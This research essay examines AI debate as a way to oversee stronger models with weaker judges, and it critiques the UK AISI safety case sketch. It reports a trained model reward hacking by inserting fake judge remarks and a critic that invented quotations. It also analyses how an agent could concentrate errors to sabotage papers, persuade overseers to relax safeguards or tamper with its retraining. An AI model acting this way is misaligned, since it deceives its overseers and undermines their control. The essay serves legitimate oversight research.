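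The studies also measured improvement from different starting points. Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 looks no worse with debate when the comparison is with consultancy, since consultancy lowered its accuracy to 76.6% and debate lowered it to 79.0%. The gains in code and logic, however, remain under the stricter comparison, because all three successful judges scored much higher with debate than when they saw only the solution.

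### The same debaters before two judges

Debate faces a harder test when the experts sincerely disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines such cases using 620 multiple-choice questions, drawn from three very difficult collections, on which two strong models gave different answers. In the main analysis, exactly one of the two models was right. Each model defended its own answer for five turns, with GPT-4o-mini or the smaller Gemma-3-4B as the judge.

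Averaged over all conditions, the judges were right 19.6% of the time on their own and 49.2% after a debate. Most of this improvement came from narrowing several options down to two, since a judge who flipped a coin between the debaters would have scored 50%. When the judges instead read arguments from the two models with no exchange between them, they scored 57.0%. They scored 62.1% with a collaborative format, in which the models looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change their answers. Always trusting the stronger model would have given 64.6%.

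When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking debated GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correct side won 69.2% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 46.8% with Gemma-3-4B. The debaters were the same two models in both cases, so their policy classes can't explain the difference. Someone who ran only the Gemma experiment might have concluded that these models couldn't argue successfully for the truth.

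On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest collection, the correct side lost more than half of its debates with every pair of debaters and both judges. The debaters may have had no honest argument that could win, or the judges may have been unable to follow one. A third judge strong enough to follow the arguments would help separate these explanations. Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one pair of debaters, and debate then slightly overtook the collaborative format. The collaborative format's results depend little on the judge, so most of the change probably came from debate working better.

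### Training against a weaker judge

Training debaters tests a judge harder than prompting them does, because trained debaters learn whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

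The gap in ability was modest. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, and the trained model peaked at about 75%. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for being right.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
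| The true answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.87%, but the difference later in training matters more. Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge by inserting remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of the solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak.

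The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Bob's critique now gave less protection. Letting Alice write a rebuttal made up for much of the loss, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had added nothing. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, but they didn't train their debaters. A round that changes no verdicts at first may still matter once the players have learned to fool the judge.

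Debate made Alice's answers more accurate, but it did not make Bob, the critic, honest. When arguing to the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A designer who checks only the final answers could therefore fail to notice that the critic routinely lies.

The run trained on true answers shows that some setting of the network's weights answers at least 77.3% of the held-out problems correctly. Debate scored 2.6 points lower, so it fell short of what the network can represent, although the run on true answers didn't also have to train a critic. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 22.7% is beyond the network. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, but training with either judge overrode the instruction, apparently because solving these problems was an easier way to win than lying about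 them.

When the researchers trained Bob on the true labels, it learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The network can therefore represent a policy that recognizes errors, which the other studies could not establish for their prompted critics. It is still unclear whether it can also represent a policy that persuades this judge of those errors. Training may need longer to find such a policy, or the judge may keep its verdict whatever a critic says. Kenton and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and mention that the judge's feedback may also be too noisy to learn from.

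In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and the judge sided with Bob on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error. If so, the designers have removed an honest policy from the game, much as the small prover in the F, S and O game cannot give its full argument.

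In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less compute. For each question they drew 50 solutions from a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They calculated what would happen if a player always used the sample that a weaker judge rated best out of up to 20. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

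Selecting the best critiques as well made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with early runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. But choosing among a few samples is much weaker than training, and the main experiment used only 28 questions. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to fool an untrained one.

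Sampling can also reveal honest arguments that training has missed. If one of 50 attempts contains an honest argument that convinces the judge, the network can produce it. An argument's absence from 50 attempts doesn't show that the network can't produce it, because the argument may become common after the weights change.

### A test that varies the size of the debater

To show that a network is too small to play honestly, an experimenter has to change only the network, keeping the judge and the rules fixed. The experimenter should know the answers to the questions, but the judge should usually get them wrong when working alone. The experimenter then trains debaters of several sizes, from the same model family, to win. Some always defend the true answer and others always defend a false one. After training, every size on the true side plays every size on the false side.

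Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the share of debates that the true side wins when a debater of size *i* defends the truth and one of size *j* defends the falsehood. When two copies of one model debate with assigned sides, the judge's accuracy is *W*(*i*, *i*). Most studies report this figure, but a developer can't use it to determine whether larger debaters defend the truth better or hide lies worse. Results from debates between models of different sizes can show this, as in the following example with invented numbers.

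| | Small debater defends the falsehood | Large debater defends the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Small debater defends the truth | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Large debater defends the truth | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The honest debater's size matters far more here than the liar's. When the large honest debater wins, it shows that an honest argument can convince this judge, so the judge isn't the reason the small honest debater loses. If the large one had also lost, the experiment would have been uninformative, because the judge or the rules might have caused both losses.

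A small debater that loses may still be able to represent a winning honest policy that training didn't find. The experimenter could check this by training the small network to imitate the large one's honest arguments. If it then wins, it can represent such a policy. If it still loses, the most likely explanation is that it lacks capacity, though imitation can fail too. A win is therefore stronger evidence than a loss, but it only shows that the policy beats the opponents in the experiment, and a better liar might still find an obfuscated argument that defeats it.

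Assigning sides also tells the honest debater the answer, so the experiment tests only its capacity to argue. In a second version, the debaters would choose their own answers, which would also test their capacity to find the correct one. Comparing the two versions would show how many of a small network's failures are mistakes about the answer.

Distinguishing a win rate of 0.50 from one of 0.60 by two standard errors takes about 200 debates on different questions for each combination of sizes, but ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set has only 120 puzzles. The experimenter also has to report win rates for the true and false sides separately. The usual way to score a debater, which *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) sets out, is to let it argue each side in turn and average its win rates. This is a fair measure of persuasiveness, but a debater that wins 80% of its debates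 when arguing for the truth and 40% when arguing for falsehoods gets the same score as one with those figures reversed.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a fixed judge but used only one size of debater. Engels and colleagues compared many debaters without training any. Elasky and colleagues increased the debater from 35 billion to 122 billion parameters, but they also increased the judge from 4 billion to 35 billion. Guan and Hou trained debaters of one, three and eight billion parameters, but training improved them so little at every size that we can't tell from the comparison what each size could have learned.

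*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports a related measurement for models that answer questions about images. A model's win rate in debates rose roughly in line with its accuracy, whereas in consultancy many models convinced the judge much more often than they were right. This is encouraging for debate, but the more accurate models may have won more often only because they defended false answers less often. Separate win rates for true and false answers would settle this. Repeating the measurement with several sizes of one model would begin to show how much capacity honest play needs.

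## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case and its assumption about capacity

A developer who wants to deploy a system trained by debate has to argue, among other things, that the system's network is large enough to play honestly. That argument would belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have promised to write safety cases or similar documents for future models. The 2025 draft by Buhl and colleagues is only a sketch of one, which sets out the claims a developer would have to defend and leaves gaps where the evidence doesn't exist yet. Pfau, a co-author, explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025) that the aim is to break a broad claim about safety into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel.

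### An AI researcher in a sealed data center

The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one to two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues focus on the risk of sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

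The company trains the agent by prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits claims into subclaims and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a share *ε*′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift past a somewhat higher limit, *ε*.
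4. An agent with an error rate of *ε* can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

An equilibrium is local if no small change to the weights would help either player, and global if no other policy would. The other three claims build on the first, and the network's capacity matters most for that claim.

### The existence subclaim

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three subclaims: that an efficient pair of models in approximate global equilibrium exists, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is approximately global. The developer can support the second subclaim by showing that further training brings less and less improvement. But two networks that are too small for honest play will also stop improving, so the developer can find this evidence even when the first subclaim is false for those networks.

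Proving that suitable debaters exist would be easy if they could have unlimited computing power. If such debaters can cross-examine each other, optimal play settles every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Buhl and colleagues call unlimited debaters unrealistic and look for an efficiency standard that real models might meet and that still allows proofs. They choose a relative standard, under which the estimator may need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. The evidence for the subclaim would be a proof that a prover and estimator meeting this standard exist.

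Such a proof wouldn't show that any particular network can play honestly. It would limit the estimator's capacity relative to the prover's, but not the prover's own capacity. If an honest prover needed a thousand times as many parameters as the developer's network has, the theorem would still be true, but the developer's prover couldn't play honestly.

A polynomial factor can also be enormous. In the earlier example with five levels, the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published after the sketch allows the estimator about 2 × 10¹² gates, each of which may call the prover. If every gate made a one-second call, one after another, the estimator would need more than 60,000 years. Theorists would normally still consider this efficient, because the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the question. A trained estimator might need far less, but a safety case has to show that it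 does. Buhl and colleagues' list of definitions includes a stricter example of efficiency, "Bob requires only slightly more compute than Alice", where Bob is the estimator. That guarantee would be much more useful to a developer, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The word "approximate" also needs a numerical threshold. In the same five-level example, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only about 0.09, while a good estimator can limit a prover that always answers wrongly to roughly zero. If "approximate" meant that neither player could gain more than 0.1 by switching strategies, a prover that never answers correctly could qualify.

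To apply the theorem to one network, a developer would have to show that its policy class contains a good enough honest prover and the estimator's replies. Strategy completeness is an assumption of this kind, but nobody has a general way to check it. Buhl and colleagues suggest a partial test in which the developer freezes the prover and keeps training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, there is some evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would then reinforce. However, an estimator of unchanged size can find only the replies in its own class. In the F, S and O game, the small critic could train forever without learning the deep check, and the lying prover would pass the test. Repeating the test with larger estimators would make it more informative.

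The sketch also has to show that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can quickly solve tabular games of this leader-and-follower type, which they call weak evidence. In a tabular game, a player has a separate entry for every situation and can set each one independently, so capacity never limits which strategies the player can represent. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their game differs from a tabular one, but their evidence also doesn't cover players with limited capacity.

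Like Barnes and Christiano, the safety case notes that a model may know something it can't easily argue for, since a deductive argument might need a very large tree of subclaims. It lists this as a reason training could take too long, but the same problem could equally keep the honest policy from fitting in the network. The problem seems especially likely in AI research, where a good researcher often can't say why one project looks more promising than another.

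### How much capacity is enough

In a May 2025 post about its research plans, UK AISI calls this style of argument an asymptotic guarantee. It is a proof that a system will meet some specification if the process that produces it gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Pfau describes the approach as a middle ground between testing, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving something about everything a particular network might output, which seems too hard. Researchers can prove that a training game has safe equilibria, then look for evidence that training has reached one.

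In terms of capacity alone, the guarantee is that for every target error rate *ε*, there is a size *P*(*ε*) such that any sufficiently well-trained network with at least *P*(*ε*) parameters has an error rate of at most *ε*.

This implies nothing about a network with fewer parameters, not even that one with slightly fewer than *P*(*ε*) parameters has an error rate only slightly above *ε*. In the F, S and O game with a shallow critic, for example, the middle-sized prover lies, although a smaller one and a larger one are honest. It is true that the prover in that game is honest with enough capacity, but this doesn't help a developer who has trained the middle-sized prover.

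A guarantee would be more useful with a formula for *P*(*ε*) that the developer could compare with the actual network. The bound on the estimator is such a formula, although it counts calls to the prover rather than parameters. It is hard to see what a formula for the prover would look like, because the size of an honest prover depends on how much there is to know about AI research.

Without a formula, the developer would have to recognize "enough" from the outside. A commenter on the forum version of the sketch, which UK AISI also posted in 2025, doubted that this is possible. They expected debaters to keep getting better at winning as training continued, so there would be no obvious point at which their play was good enough to reveal what they know.

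Buhl and colleagues define the limit of this improvement as a computation, *M*, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide every branch. *M* would take too much computation to run, so debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers with less. If *M* gives false answers to some questions, larger networks will only reproduce those answers more faithfully. Buhl and colleagues note that *M* could give false answers if a debater defines a term differently in different subclaims and the judge, who sees only the ends of the branches, doesn't notice.

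### Where the remaining errors fall

Even if a network is large enough, the guarantee covers only a share 1 − *ε* of cases. UK AISI warns that the worst case for safety is a model capable enough to choose which questions it fails on, whereas learning theory usually treats the failures as random.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one bad action per run on average, and that sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions. If the errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more, and those errors would seldom combine to cause harm. An agent that chose its errors could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take five well-placed bad actions in the other. It could then sabotage 20% of its papers with the same 0.1% error rate.

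Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judges' verdicts fail, so they treat every error as if it led to the worst available outcome, as it would if the agent were a perfectly competent adversary. To argue that the system is safe, the developer estimates *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and argues that the agent can't take that many in one run.

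They propose to support this by calculating the expected number of bad actions. In the example, the expected number is one and *Z* is five, so a fifth of the runs could go wrong. An average isn't enough if the agent can concentrate its errors in a few runs, so the developer would need a limit that holds in each run. Buhl and colleagues point out that the runs also have to be isolated from one another, because otherwise an agent could spread its sabotage over several of them.

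Errors caused by too little capacity occur on the tasks the network can't do, rather than at random or by choice. If a network can't handle some kind of statistical reasoning, it may go wrong whenever that reasoning comes up. Such reasoning might be needed in 0.1% of the cases in training but 5% of the actions in one project, which would then contain about 50 errors. These errors would be less dangerous than errors that serve a plan, but debate training might have taught the prover to hide them, as it does in the F, S and O game.

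Buhl and colleagues hope that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, in which case the errors that survive debate might not matter much. This is plausible when an error survives because the judge overlooked it, but less convincing when the critic couldn't find it, since a flaw can be both very hard to find and very harmful.

A model could also do damage without making any errors. Pfau's example is an assistant that gives only reasonable answers but steers its users away from a line of research it knows about. His team has considered another game, in which the best policy picks among good solutions in a way that looks random to a limited class of tests. The protection would depend on which tests are in the class, much as a debate depends on which checks the critic can carry out.

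Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones, but the theorem by Lechner and colleagues means that this isn't guaranteed. With *k* wrong verdicts, debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a faultless judge may make on the order of *dk*, though a randomized strategy can always keep the expected number to 16*dk* or fewer. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, debaters who cooperate average fewer than nine mistakes with a faultless judge, however many questions they face. When the judge errs at random, they average at least one and a half mistakes for every wrong verdict. These are worst-case problems, and debaters may do better on real questions. The debaters in these theorems can use any strategy, so their extra mistakes come from the judge's wrong verdicts, not from a policy class that is too small.

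### Whether continued training helps

The third and fourth claims rely on a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues take this idea from Paul Christiano. If *r* is the most damage any one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, then *rk* has to be small compared with everything at stake. The sealed data center is meant to keep *r* small. Training continues during deployment, with debates about the agent's answers and actions providing the reward.

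Ignoring constants, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, would then be at most

*rk*√*T* + *rε*′*T*.

The first term covers the time the agent needs to adapt, and the second covers the errors that remain at equilibrium. The table uses *r* = 1, *k* = 100 and *ε*′ = 1%.

| Decisions | First term (adapting) | Second term (remaining errors) |
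|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁸ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Retraining more often makes the first term smaller, and its average per decision shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The second term stays at 1% of decisions however long training continues. When the honest policy is outside the class, the resulting errors belong in the second term, because more training doesn't change which policies the weights can produce.

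Retraining can still help a network like the earlier one, which could learn to argue honestly about chemistry or law but not both. If the company starts asking only about law, retraining can make the network honest about law, though it will no longer be honest about chemistry. A developer could use this by keeping the agent's questions narrow, as the sketch already does by excluding questions that involve value judgments.

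If a single kind of question is too hard for the network, retraining may even do harm. Buhl and colleagues write that deployed systems face "the same optimisation pressure towards truthfulness" as in training. In the F, S and O game, however, training pushes a small prover with a small critic toward the obfuscated argument. Each round of retraining would reward that argument again, and even a prover that started out honest would learn to lie.

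Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. The developer trains a version of the model as a checker, has it debate the paper *n* times, and uses the paper only if it is judged true every time. If each debate had an independent one-in-two chance of exposing a flaw, the chance that ten debates would all miss it would be 1 in 1,024. But if the checker lacks the capacity to find the flaw, all ten debates will miss it and the false paper will pass the check.

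A larger network might supply the missing policy, but it would be a new system, so the developer would have to defend the first three claims again. The agent could also decline to answer. In the sketch, the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Doing the same for questions beyond the network's capacity would require some way to recognize them, and a network that wins by bluffing has no incentive to report that it can't answer.

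A member of the team conceded in the forum discussion that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch. The member said the team hadn't stressed enough that the safeguards might fail, for instance because the agent persuades people to relax them or interferes with its own retraining inside the data center. The team had spent less time on this claim because it wanted to move on to high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous and retraining afterward would come too late.

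### Work since the sketch

The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that a suitable estimator exists, which is part of the missing proof. It doesn't settle whether polynomial-time algorithms could produce the debaters, a question the sketch had listed as open.

UK AISI's alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program. Its research agenda includes learning theory because UK AISI says alignment can break down when learning fails. UK AISI explains that a model might do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting.

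In 2026, Irving, Pfau and several colleagues founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on the theory and practice of alignment. Its founders' claims about asymptotic guarantees are more guarded than those in the 2025 documents. They write that some reinforcement learning algorithms have such guarantees but neural networks don't, and that they don't aim to prove any for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees that rest on assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. This plan seems realistic, but it means a safety case for a particular network would still need separate evidence that the network is large enough.

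One of Resolution's research topics is which equilibria training can reach. Its founders write that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't get to them. This work will have to address both capacity and learning, and Resolution now has the money for it. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes plans for small and medium-sized experiments without large training runs. Those plans rule out testing the largest debaters, but they would allow an experiment that trains small debaters of several sizes against one fixed judge.
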